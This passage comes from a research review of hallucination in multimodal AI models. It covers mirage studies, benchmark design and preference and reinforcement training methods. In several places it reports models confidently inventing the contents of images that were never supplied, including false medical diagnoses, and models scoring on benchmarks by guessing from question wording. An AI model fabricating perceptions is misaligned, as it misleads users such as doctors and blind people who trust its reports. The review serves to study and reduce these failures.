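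Both methods can label an answerable question as unanswerable. Shuffling can do this with a question like "Is it daytime?", which suits almost any outdoor photograph. Most of the other mismatches will be obvious, which makes them poor practice for subtle cases. The written questions are subtler, but GPT-4o both writes and checks them. If it overlooks a small "closed" sign in a shop window, it may write a question about whether the shop is open and then confirm that the question can't be answered from the photograph.

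### When there is no picture at all

A simpler way to make a visual question unanswerable is to send it without its image. This also happens by accident, when an upload fails or a user forgets to attach the image.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) built a test called Phantom-0 from 200 questions about images that were never provided, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from brain scans to birds and newspapers. They sent the questions without further instructions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and had GPT-5 judge whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. On average, the models confidently described a nonexistent image more than 60% of the time, which Asadi and colleagues call a mirage.

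The invented details could be precise. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro answered ninety-eight. When asked to identify an object in the sky, it described Mars, GPT-4.1 described Saturn, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. In this experiment, the prompt falsely stated that one image was attached. Many more of the model's answers named a disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, than reported a normal result or refused to give a diagnosis. A real system could produce the same prompt if it recorded an attachment and then lost the file.

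Prompt wording had a large effect. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Consumer chat applications detected missing images more often than the same companies' APIs, but adding a line stating that there was one attachment removed most of this advantage.

A later study, *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026), reports similar rates on a much larger test. Its 19,004 samples included unrelated and blank images, and 14 recent models produced mirages in 57.3% to 75.0% of cases, so the problem extends to images that are present but useless.

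### How much the benchmarks depend on seeing

Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six well-known benchmarks of image and video understanding, once with the visual material and once without it. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without it.

On several of the benchmarks, the prompt required the model to select exactly one answer, so declining would have broken the instructions. The experiment therefore shows how well the models can guess, but not how often they would guess if they were allowed to decline.

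Chance also accounts for part of the accuracy a model keeps without the images. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with the images and about 48% without them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing would give 25%. Subtracting that from both scores lowers the share to about 45%, which is still large for a test of visual understanding.

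The most striking example of guessing was a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading multimodal model they tested, and the average radiologist by more than 10%. It must have relied on patterns in the questions and answer options, because it couldn't see the images.

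This also undermines the sampling procedure. A question counts as known if the model answers it correctly ten times out of ten, but the model may be guessing from the wording. Drawing ten more samples without the image would help to check for this. If the answers stay the same, there is no evidence that the model needed the image.

Asadi and colleagues suggest cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the models being compared answers correctly without the image. Doing this to three benchmarks left about a quarter of the questions and changed how the models ranked on two of the benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

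GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA does not show that it can barely read a microscope image. Cleaning can push a score below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, because it removes every question that was guessed correctly from the text alone. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier guesses would score zero. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures. GPT-5.1 clearly does use images, since it still scored 67.1% on the cleaned MMMU-Pro.

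### Why ordinary training leaves the problem in place

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, a paper from October 2026, offers an explanation based on the training loss. Suppose a developer trains a model on images V, questions Q and answers A by making the recorded answers more likely. Write H for the average uncertainty that remains about the answer. The lowest possible loss for a model that uses the image is H(A | Q, V), and for one that ignores it, H(A | Q). The difference,

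H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the wording almost gives the answer away, this difference is tiny, and a model can reach nearly the lowest possible loss without looking. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that the accuracy gained from the image varied from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten domains. At least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of the questions.

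The other reason is that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to them. Two models that behave identically when given the right image have the same training loss, even if one declines to answer when the image is missing and the other reports a fractured wrist. Training on more data of the same kind therefore doesn't favor the model that declines.

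A model might still learn to decline from other parts of its training, such as conversations in which someone forgets an attachment. The argument also doesn't apply if a developer trains the model on examples with missing images and rewards the right response. But it shows that scaling up the usual training would not by itself correct this behaviour.

### Mirages when the picture is there

A model that can answer without an image might also ignore an image it receives. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (32 billion parameters).

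They asked the model each question with and without the image, and labelled the reply it gave with the image. They called that reply "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in very similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, when not shown the image, said it couldn't answer. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the image, question and reply).

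To stop the probes from relying on the topic, the researchers paired replies to slightly different phrasings of the same question about the same image. One reply in each pair was mirage-like and the other wasn't. A basic probe labelled 72% of the replies correctly for Ovis and 61% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. A probe that compared the two replies in each pair reached 92% and 77%, but a model in ordinary use has no matched reply to compare with.

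So the activations carry some trace of this behaviour even when an image is present. But the labels are only a proxy, because someone who guesses that a banana is yellow and then looks at it will also give the same answer twice, even though the second answer may come from looking.

Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that two processes produce mirages. Sometimes the model answers from patterns in the text, and sometimes it builds something like a false image internally and answers from that. They base this partly on how well the probes worked on different benchmarks. If they are right, rewriting questions to remove textual clues would address only the first process.

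### MoHoBench and questions about real pictures

Missing images are an extreme case. In *MoHoBench* (2026), Zhu, Duan and colleagues tested 28 multimodal models on 12,158 unanswerable questions about 2,334 pictures that the models could see. The questions are of four types:

- Context-dependent questions need information from outside the picture, such as why some elephants have gathered by the water.
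- False-premise questions contradict the picture, for instance by asking how the elephants keep warm in a blizzard that isn't there.
- Vague questions have no clear referent, such as one about the colour of "the thing" behind the elephants.
- Subjective or philosophical questions ask for an opinion or a moral judgement.

On average, the models declined only 21.3% of the questions. The rate was 55.3% for a Llama 3.2 model with 90 billion parameters and 7.4% for QVQ, which has 72 billion. Phi-3.5, with 4.2 billion, declined 30%. Excluding OpenAI's models, whose sizes are not public, the correlation between model size and refusal rate was 0.46, so size accounted for about a fifth of the variation.

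These rates are probably lower than the same models would reach on an ordinary mix of unanswerable questions. To build the benchmark, Zhu, Duan and colleagues had five strong models try the candidate questions and kept only the questions that at least three of the models attempted to answer. This is a reasonable way to collect hard cases, but it guarantees that some of the models tested later do badly.

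The subjective questions, which make up a third of the benchmark, are also a doubtful test of honesty. If someone asks whether a photograph evokes the connection between living beings, a thoughtful "yes" gives them no false information. In a smaller experiment with five models, refusal rates were about 4% for subjective questions, 12% for vague ones, 30% for context-dependent ones and 67% for false premises. The models were fairly good at detecting when a question contradicted the picture. They often answered questions that need outside context, which is more worrying than answering subjective ones.

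In the same experiment, the researchers degraded the images. With two kinds of added visual noise, all five models refused less often, by 1.4 to 8.4 percentage points, whereas a cautious person would become less willing to answer as a picture got worse. Zhu, Duan and colleagues suspect that the models still pick up fragments of the scene and treat them as enough to answer the question. Changing the contrast had mixed effects.

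### What developers have found in their own models

OpenAI tested how its models respond to missing images before Asadi and colleagues published their results. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and measured how often a model's reply was deceptive. The rate was 87% for its earlier model o3 and 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version. OpenAI's launch announcement describes these replies as confident answers about images that did not exist.

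OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation. It gave the model tasks with important content removed, including questions whose image was unavailable, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the standard training objective lacks a reward for this.

The improvement only partly carried over to other kinds of impossible question. On AbstentionBench, a test of questions that are underspecified or have no answer, GPT-5's reasoning version correctly abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, up from 44% for o3. The 9% rate on OpenAI's missing-image test is also hard to reconcile with the high mirage rates on Phantom-0, where GPT-5 was among the models tested. The two tests use different questions, prompts and definitions of failure, and OpenAI's closely resembles the training it describes, so a low rate on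 one is weak evidence about the other.

Anthropic runs a similar test for what it calls input hallucinations. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the company's results, describes 500 prompts with absent attachments or unfilled placeholders, and another 500 that call for tools the model doesn't have. Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing context 93.8% of the time, compared with 91.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 did better with missing tools, at 89.5% compared with 84.8% for Mythos Preview. Attachments can be documents as well as pictures, so these figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

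Newer models don't always handle missing information better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asks for much less context than GPT-5.2 in health conversations, and lists this as a weakness when information may be missing. Yet GPT-5.4's overall score on the same set of criteria rose from 94.5% to 96.6%. OpenAI also began to estimate rates of deceptive behaviour on a sample of realistic conversations. This better shows how often users encounter such behaviour, but a rare event like a failed upload could easily go unnoticed in the average.

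In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and otherwise fills routine gaps from context. That is sensible when an instruction is ambiguous, but a model should not fill in a missing X-ray from context, so a missing-image test is still needed.

### Do limits cause errors, or does answering?

The argument of Wang and colleagues runs from limits to errors, but a limit produces an error only if the model answers anyway. If U is the share of questions beyond a model's limits, r the share of those that it refuses, and g the chance that an answer it does give is right, then

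errors beyond the limits = U × (1 − r) × (1 − g)

Better perception and knowledge reduce U, while training a model to refuse raises r. If the argument for refusal is right, we should be able to change r a good deal without changing what the model knows.

The comparison of GPT-5-mini with o4-mini on SimpleQA comes close to testing this. According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-5-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, while o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini declined about half the questions and could perhaps have answered some of them, so the two models' knowledge may differ more than their accuracy suggests. Even so, models with similar accuracy can make very different numbers of errors.

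The evidence for questions about images comes from MoHoBench, a benchmark in which every question is unanswerable. Zhu, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on honest replies, and its refusal rate rose from 28.9% to 98.9%. A model that refused everything would also do well on this benchmark, but this model's score on MMMU, an earlier version of MMMU-Pro, fell only from 50.9% to 49.8%, which shows that it had not started refusing everything. That doesn't rule out over-refusal on everyday photographs. The quality of its explanations for refusing also fell, from 7.0 to 3.1 on a ten-point scale.

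So a model's limits and its tendency to answer beyond them do seem at least partly separate, as the argument requires. This doesn't make refusal the better remedy. Suppose 40 of 100 questions lie beyond a model's limits, and it answers all 40 wrongly. Training that brings 20 of them within its limits removes 20 errors, and so does training it to refuse 20. But 20 more correct answers add 40 points to the trust score, while 20 refusals add only 20.

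### Which errors a better model would still make

For questions within the extrinsic boundary, then, improving the model's capability is the better remedy wherever a developer can do so. A more capable model could correct both the suitcase count and the name of Drummond's sitter, although it would still fail on some obscure facts and unreadable details.

Training can't reduce the number of unanswerable questions, because that depends on what users ask and which uploads fail. A model that can see there is no dog in the kitchen must still be disposed to decline a question about the dog. An experiment by Asadi and colleagues suggests that telling a model what is missing can change how it responds. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess, its accuracy was lower in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects than when they didn't mention the missing image. They infer that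 the model behaves more conservatively when told that the image is missing, and otherwise answers as if it could see one. They did not examine the model's internal workings, and the extra instruction may have affected its answers in other ways.

More capability could make some of these failures harder to detect. A model that knows more medicine can make a better guess at a diagnosis from a patient's age and symptoms. It will be right more often, so benchmarks will record fewer errors. But if the X-ray never reached the model, its reply may still describe a shadow on the left lung, and the doctor who reads it will think the model examined the scan.

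## Improving perception with preference training

Preference optimisation is the standard way to stop multimodal models from describing things that aren't in a picture. Much of the work that Wang and colleagues consider insufficient uses it, and they cite two of the best-known methods, RLHF-V and RLAIF-V. Almost all methods of this kind use the DPO loss or a close variant. They differ in where the pairs of replies come from and what they add to the loss, and most try to fix a fault in an earlier method.

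### How researchers count hallucinations

Most of the papers use the same three benchmarks:

- Object HalBench asks a model to describe 300 photographs in detail, and compares the objects in each description with a list of what the photograph contains.
- AMBER does much the same with 1,004 pictures. It also measures coverage, the share of the objects in a picture that the description mentions.
- MMHal-Bench has 96 questions about images. GPT-4 rates each answer from zero to six, and a rating below three counts as a hallucination.

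Unless stated otherwise, the percentages below are the share of replies that contain at least one hallucination. They depend on the details of the test. Published Object HalBench results for the original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 range from 49.7% to 56.5%, so comparing methods within one paper is safest.

### People correct the wrong words

People usually give feedback by ranking whole replies. Ranking is difficult when one long description gets the time on a clock wrong and another invents a person, and it doesn't identify which words were wrong. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to rewrite only the wrong parts of a reply. The original then serves as the rejected reply and the corrected version as the preferred one.

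The corrections covered about 1,400 prompts. The average reply had 64 words and between two and three corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

Ordinary DPO gives every token in a reply equal weight. RLHF-V gives the corrected tokens a larger weight, γ, when it computes the log-probability of a reply:

log π(y) = (1/N) × [ sum of log p over unchanged tokens + γ × sum of log p over corrected tokens ]

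Here p is the probability of each token given the image, the question and the preceding tokens. N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, which stops longer replies from getting higher scores.

The base model, Muffin, has 13 billion parameters. Its hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. In a broader test, people checked 146 replies for all kinds of error and found hallucinations in 55.5% of them, down from 74.7%.

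Besides changing the loss, Yu, Yao and colleagues stopped cropping training images at random and fine-tuned the model on answers written by people. They found that both steps helped. Developers often crop images this way, but it can remove an object that the accompanying text still mentions, so the model learns to describe something it can't see. Some hallucinations therefore come from carelessly prepared training data, and a developer can remove them without teaching the model to refuse.

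### Open models as judges

Human corrections are slow and expensive to collect. The same research group replaced the human annotators with freely available models. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, build their pairs as follows:

1. The model being trained writes several replies to the same prompt, which differ only through random sampling and so have a similar style.
2. A language model splits each reply into single factual claims.
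3. Each claim becomes a yes/no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?", and an open multimodal model answers it. The claim is rejected if "no" is more probable than "yes".
4. The reply with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one.

They also discard pairs whose preferred reply is too short, until the preferred and rejected replies differ in length by less than a word on average. After a round of DPO, the updated model writes new replies and the process repeats.

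People agreed with 96.7% of the preferences produced by checking claims separately, but with only 66.7% when the open model judged whole replies.

With the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT as judge, RLAIF-V reduced the smaller LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 54.5% to 10.5% on Object HalBench and from 67.1% to 44.5% in the 146-reply test. OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, improved by judging its own replies, and its rate on Object HalBench fell from 19.4% to 4.5%.

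When asked about its claims one at a time, OmniLMM could reject many that it had made itself. At least some of its errors were therefore about things it could perceive, and better training could correct them.

### One pair, worked through

Suppose a photograph shows four tagged suitcases and a man sitting under a clock that reads ten past nine. The model writes two descriptions:

- "Four suitcases have tags, the clock reads 11:20, and a man sits beside them."
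- "Three suitcases have tags, the clock reads 11:20, and a dog sits beside them."

The judge rejects the time in both descriptions. In the second, it also rejects the number of suitcases and the dog. The first description, with four suitcases, is preferred because it has only one rejected claim, while the second has three.

Before training, let the log-probabilities of the two descriptions be −40 and −38, which makes the worse one about seven times as likely. Suppose training changes them to −38 and −41. In the notation of the DPO loss, h is then +2 for the preferred description and −3 for the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to

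−log σ(0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3)) = −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.47

The better description is now about 20 times as likely as the worse one.

This pair teaches the model about the suitcases and the dog, but very little about the clock, because both descriptions give the same wrong time. The model could also reduce the loss without using the photograph, for instance by learning that dogs rarely belong in descriptions of luggage.

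Another weakness of the scoring is that it subtracts for false claims but gives no credit for true ones, so "A man sits beside some luggage" would beat both descriptions. A refusal would do equally well, since it makes no claims. In practice, LLaVA-1.5 rarely refuses, and the length rule would probably remove a pair with such a short winner. However, a long description can still avoid mentioning anything doubtful.

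### Making the picture matter

To stop a model from learning preferences from the text alone, *mDPO* (2024) adds a comparison in which the reply stays the same and only the image changes. Let m be the original image and m′ a version with part of it cropped away. The extra term is

L_image = −log σ( β·h(y⁺ | m) − β·h(y⁺ | m′) )

If training makes "four suitcases" more likely by the same factor with either image, this term stays at 0.69. It falls only if training increases the reply's likelihood by a larger factor with the full image than with the other one.

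mDPO also adds an anchor, which keeps the preferred reply from becoming less likely:

L_anchor = −log σ( β·h(y⁺ | m) − δ )

Later papers set δ to zero. In the suitcase example, h is +2 for the preferred description, so the anchor term is 0.60. If both descriptions had become less likely, with h at −1 and −6, the ordinary DPO loss would still be 0.47, but the anchor term would rise to 0.74.

*LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) compared plain DPO with mDPO by training the smaller LLaVA-1.5 on the same 10,000 preference pairs. On Object HalBench, the model's hallucination rate fell from 49.7% to 42.3% with plain DPO and to 30.7% with mDPO. On AMBER, plain DPO raised the rate slightly, from 31.9% to 33.7%, while mDPO reduced it to 27.5%.

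Their own method replaces the random crop with a series of images that hide more and more of an important object. It trains the model to assign a higher probability to the preferred reply when more of the object is visible. This reduced the hallucination rates to 24.3% on Object HalBench and 26.4% on AMBER.

There is a mathematical problem with mDPO's image term. The shared term in the derivation of DPO doesn't cancel when the two sides of the comparison use different images. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, point this out and propose a symmetric version, SymMPO. It finds a similar image m′ with its own correct reply y′, and uses the loss

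−log σ( β·h(y | m) − β·h(y′ | m) ) − log σ( β·h(y′ | m′) − β·h(y | m′) )

Each half of SymMPO's objective compares two replies to the same image, so the term they share cancels. If one photograph shows four tagged suitcases and another shows two, the model must prefer "four" for the first and "two" for the second. A model that ignores the pictures can't do better on both halves at once. SymMPO also includes the ordinary DPO loss, an anchor term and a term that keeps the two preferences similar in strength.

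Liu and colleagues trained models with DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same 21,400 images and prompts. Before this training, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 had a hallucination rate of 56.2% on MMHal-Bench. The rate fell to 49.0% with DPO, 50.0% with mDPO and 42.7% with SymMPO. But the benchmark has only 96 questions, so SymMPO's advantage over DPO amounts to six questions.

Plain DPO did better on Object HalBench, with a hallucination rate of 12.9% against 19.9% for mDPO and 19.5% for SymMPO. Liu and colleagues suspect the reason is that their training pairs were based on automatically written captions, which describe the overall scene better than fine details. mDPO did better than plain DPO on this benchmark with one set of training data and worse with another, so the choice of data can matter more than the image term.

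In another of their experiments, the second images were completely black. SymMPO did worse, which they attribute to the lack of a meaningful reply for the model to learn. But a model asked about suitcases in a black picture could sensibly reply that it can't see any. mDPO was more effective here because it needs no separate reply for the second image. It makes "four" less likely when the picture is useless, but doesn't teach the model what to write instead. A developer who wanted a refusal there would have to include one as the preferred reply.

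### Training on replies the model would write

Corrections can also fail because they differ too much from what the model would write itself. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls such replies "off-policy" and uses "on-policy" for replies the model is reasonably likely to produce.

DPO's ideal model only reweights the reference model's replies, multiplying each reply's probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescaling. Suppose the reference model gives a corrected reply a probability of one in a billion. With a reward of 1 and β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000. That raises the probability to only about one in 45,000 before rescaling, so the model will almost never write the reply.

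Yang and colleagues found that plain DPO hardly changed the average log-probability of 200 heavily corrected replies. This doesn't establish their broader claim that DPO can never learn strictly off-policy replies. That claim is true if the reference probability is zero, but language models give every reply some probability, and RLHF-V did reduce hallucinations with corrected replies.

Their method, OPA-DPO, has GPT-4V correct the model's replies with as few changes as possible. It then fine-tunes the model on these corrections and on reference answers, so that this data becomes on-policy. The fine-tuned model serves as the reference for DPO, which gives extra weight to the wrong sentences and adds an anchor and a term that uses images with 30% of the pixels hidden. The whole process uses 4,800 examples.

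The table gives their results for the smaller LLaVA-1.5. The mDPO figures come from its own paper, but Yang and colleagues retested the other models.

| Version | Object HalBench, hallucination rate | AMBER, hallucination rate | AMBER, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7% | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| mDPO | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |
| RLAIF-V | 16.0% | 16.2% | 50.4% |
| OPA-DPO, fine-tuning only | 28.0% | 23.2% | 52.8% |
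| OPA-DPO, complete | 13.0% | 11.6% | 47.9% |

Without the fine-tuning step, the rate on AMBER was 22.6%, so making the corrections on-policy helped a lot. Fine-tuning alone produced about half of the total reduction, and coverage rose slightly. The DPO step produced the rest, but coverage fell by almost five percentage points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their models adopt a "slightly conservative strategy" and may leave out ambiguous details.

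RLAIF-V trains on the model's own replies, but its preferred replies may contain errors, like the wrong time in the suitcase example. In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to decide whether a reply contains any hallucination. The model writes five replies to each prompt, and a reply can be preferred only if the classifier finds no hallucination in it. They also change the loss to give more weight to pairs of replies that the model can't yet clearly tell apart.

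This reduced the smaller LLaVA-1.5's rate from 61% to 30% on MMHal-Bench and from 55.0% to 12.3% on Object HalBench. Coverage on AMBER fell from 51.6% to 48.6%. In a separate comparison using the standard loss, the Object HalBench rate rose from 13.7% to 24.3% when reference answers replaced the model's own preferred replies.

They discard a prompt if all five replies contain hallucinations, since none can serve as a good example. Wang and colleagues would probably class many of those questions as unknown and pair them with refusals. This selection, like the Qwen team's filter for reinforcement learning, removes the questions where a refusal would be most useful.

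On-policy replies can still reflect language habits more than the picture. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) tries to prevent this with a method called ViPSy. The model first captions a photograph several times, and an image generator draws a new picture from each caption. A larger multimodal model compares these pictures with the original and lists the objects that keep appearing. The model then writes eight descriptions with the list as a hint, and the larger model picks the best and worst. Ordinary DPO then trains the model on this pair without the hint.

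ViPSy reduced the hallucination rate of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model from 51.3% to 4.0% on Object HalBench, and from 36.8% to 9.6% on AMBER. Newer models improved much less. An average of five hallucination measures from these two benchmarks fell by 85% for LLaVA-1.5, but by 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for InternVL3.5. Most of the evidence for preference training comes from LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023, so a developer with a recent model will probably see a smaller improvement than that evidence suggests.

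### What the benchmarks say about refusals

A model that answered "I can't describe this picture" to every prompt would get a perfect hallucination score on Object HalBench, because it would never mention an object that isn't in the picture. AMBER's hallucination rate would also miss this problem, though its coverage score would reveal it. MMHal-Bench also rates how informative an answer is, so a refusal could get a low score even if it didn't count as a hallucination. None of these measures distinguishes a justified refusal from an unnecessary one.

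Several papers also use POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. These questions have a correct answer even when the object is absent, so if the picture shows an empty kitchen, the answer to "Is there a dog?" is "no". Asking what breed the dog is tests something else, because the model has to reject the question's premise.

Yu, Xu and colleagues tested the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and three further-trained versions on a misleading question from MMHal-Bench. Only the version trained with their full method detected the problem. This suggests that training for accurate descriptions can help with false premises, but one example is too few to tell how often.

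The benchmark comparisons above don't report refusal rates on unanswerable questions, so they don't show whether a model that has learned not to mention dogs that aren't in an image will also decline to name their breed when asked. The training pairs mostly contrast better and worse answers, so they give the model few examples of declining to answer.

### Seeing better or saying less

A model can avoid object hallucinations by recognising objects more accurately or by mentioning fewer of them. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) tried to separate these effects in four publicly available preference-trained versions of the smaller LLaVA-1.5: RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO.

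Lee had each model describe 500 photographs and measured recall, the share of objects in the photographs that the descriptions named. All four versions made fewer mistakes than the original but had lower recall.

Lee tested how much of the improvement came from shorter replies by making the original model stop earlier. A language model ends its reply by generating a special token, and raising that token's score makes it stop sooner. Lee raised the score until the original model's recall matched each trained version's, then compared their errors.

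In the original model's descriptions, 14.4% of object mentions were wrong, compared with 3.4% in RLAIF-V's. When the original model stopped early enough to match RLAIF-V's recall, about 7.7% of its mentions were wrong. Early stopping therefore achieved 6.7 points of this 11.0-point reduction, or 61%. The last column below gives this share for the first 500 photographs and for a second set of 500.

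| Model | Recall | Wrong object mentions | Share of the improvement that early stopping reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 80.5% | 14.4% | – |
| RLAIF-V | 68.4% | 3.4% | 61%, 58% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 65.1% | 3.9% | 77%, 61% |
| CSR | 66.0% | 5.5% | 86%, 74% |
| HA-DPO | 76.2% | 12.1% | too uncertain to estimate |

However, the trained models don't lose recall simply by stopping sooner. RLAIF-V wrote slightly longer descriptions than the original model, 93 words against 90, but named an average of 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2. When Lee made RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write more, the models recovered only 2–9% of the lost recall, and at least 94% of the added object mentions repeated something already named. RLAIF-V's scoring rule, which penalises false claims and gives no credit for true ones, might explain its results, although Lee's experiment doesn't test this.

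The pattern is similar for yes/no questions. On POPE, RLAIF-V was 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than the original model. Lee could nearly reproduce RLAIF-V's accuracy by making the original model answer "no" more often.

Some of the improvement remains after accounting for recall. At equal recall, RLAIF-V's share of wrong mentions was 4.3 to 5.0 points lower than the original model's, CHAIR-DPO's was 2.4 to 4.6 points lower, and CSR's was 1.3 to 2.5 points lower, while HA-DPO showed no measurable gain. On AMBER, where RLAIF-V's coverage hardly fell, early stopping reproduced only 20% of its improvement.

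Nam and Jeong provide more direct evidence of better perception. They let training change LLaVA-1.5's image encoder, then tested the encoder without the language model. A simple classifier trained on eight examples per category identified 60.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, up from 59.3%. The full model's accuracy on MMVP, a test of visual understanding, rose from 23.3% to 30.6%. These gains are much smaller than the fall in hallucinations. They don't report AMBER's coverage score in their main comparison, so we can't tell how much of that fall came from the model saying less.

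Preference training also does not always improve vision. In the same tests, RLAIF-V had an accuracy of 42.4% on CV-Bench, another visual benchmark, compared with 61.9% for the original model. Lee found no significant difference between RLAIF-V and the original on MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions.

Lee's study covers only object naming, using one old model and one prompt. It doesn't test OPA-DPO or ViPSy. The estimates are also uncertain (RLAIF-V's 61% has a 95% interval of 48–74%), and even when early stopping reproduces an improvement, training may have produced it differently. But the results are strong enough that hallucination rates shouldn't be published without recall or coverage.

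### What fewer false statements are worth

Researchers who use preference training could reply that saying less is a good way for a model to become more trustworthy. Wang and colleagues have little reason to disagree, since they also want models to stay silent when they would otherwise be wrong.

In a rough comparison based on Lee's figures, the original model named about 2.4 kinds of object correctly and 0.8 wrongly per photograph, while RLAIF-V named about 2.0 correctly and 0.2 wrongly. If a model gains one point for each correct object and loses λ points for each wrong one, RLAIF-V scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.5. When λ is 1, as in the trust score, RLAIF-V scores about 1.8 and the original about 1.5. The other three trained models also score higher than the original at that penalty.

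So preference training makes LLaVA-1.5's descriptions more trustworthy unless errors matter much less than omissions. A trained model that makes fewer errors at the same recall is better if errors carry any penalty at all. Those who argue for refusal have to accept that training for accurate descriptions already achieves part of what refusals are supposed to achieve.

But leaving something out of a description is different from declining to answer a question. If a blind person asks what is on a kitchen counter and the model omits a knife because its confidence is low, the person can't tell that anything is missing. After a refusal, they would at least know to ask someone else. If they ask directly whether the object by the sink is a knife, the model has to answer, express uncertainty or decline, and a low hallucination rate on descriptions is poor evidence of which it will do.

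## Improving reasoning with reinforcement learning

A model can recognise every line in a geometry diagram and still give the wrong angle, because finding the angle takes several steps of reasoning. Many developers now improve this kind of reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. This training raises scores in mathematics, but it can also change how much a model relies on the picture and how readily it declines to answer.

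### Training a model to work through a problem

A multimodal model normally goes straight from the question to its answer. Zhu and colleagues describe the alternative, chain of thought, in which the model first writes out intermediate steps. If r stands for the whole chain of steps, v for the image and x for the question, the probability of an answer y becomes

P(y | v, x) = sum over all chains r of P(r | v, x) × P(y | r, v, x)

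The answer now depends on the model's own written reasoning as well as the picture, so a mistake in the reasoning can carry over into the answer.

Models trained to write long chains of reasoning are called reasoning models. Some developers first fine-tune the model on worked solutions, while others go straight to reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, often with GRPO, a rule checks the format and the final answer but not the steps, so a model can misread a diagram and still get the full reward if it reaches the right number.

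In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL on 2,100 geometry problems, with five replies to each. The 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four benchmarks of visual mathematics rose from 39.7% to 44.7%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 50.9% to 53.5%. With a more varied set of 7,000 problems, the models reached 48.2% and 55.3%.

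The benefits vary by task. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared five open reasoning models with their original versions on 12 kinds of task and often found only marginal gains on average. They suspect that developers train these models too heavily on mathematics. A commercial model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, improved more consistently.

Jin and colleagues also compared direct answers with step-by-step ones. Writing out the steps improved average performance by 6.1% in mathematics and 4.9% on questions about several images, but lowered it by 4.8% in counting objects and 3.3% on questions that need outside knowledge. The questions about the suitcase tags and the sitter in Drummond's painting are of these last two kinds.

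### Longer reasoning and weaker perception

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. All eight hallucinated more across five perception benchmarks. On four of these, the original models did best, models trained only with reinforcement learning came next, and models first fine-tuned on worked solutions did worst.

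To find out why, they looked at attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it writes the next one. Compared with its non-reasoning counterpart, the reasoning model they examined gave less attention to the image and more to the instruction. When they made its reasoning chains longer, attention to the image fell further. In one example, the model correctly identified a grey wall after a chain of normal length, but its attention shifted away from the image when it reasoned for longer.

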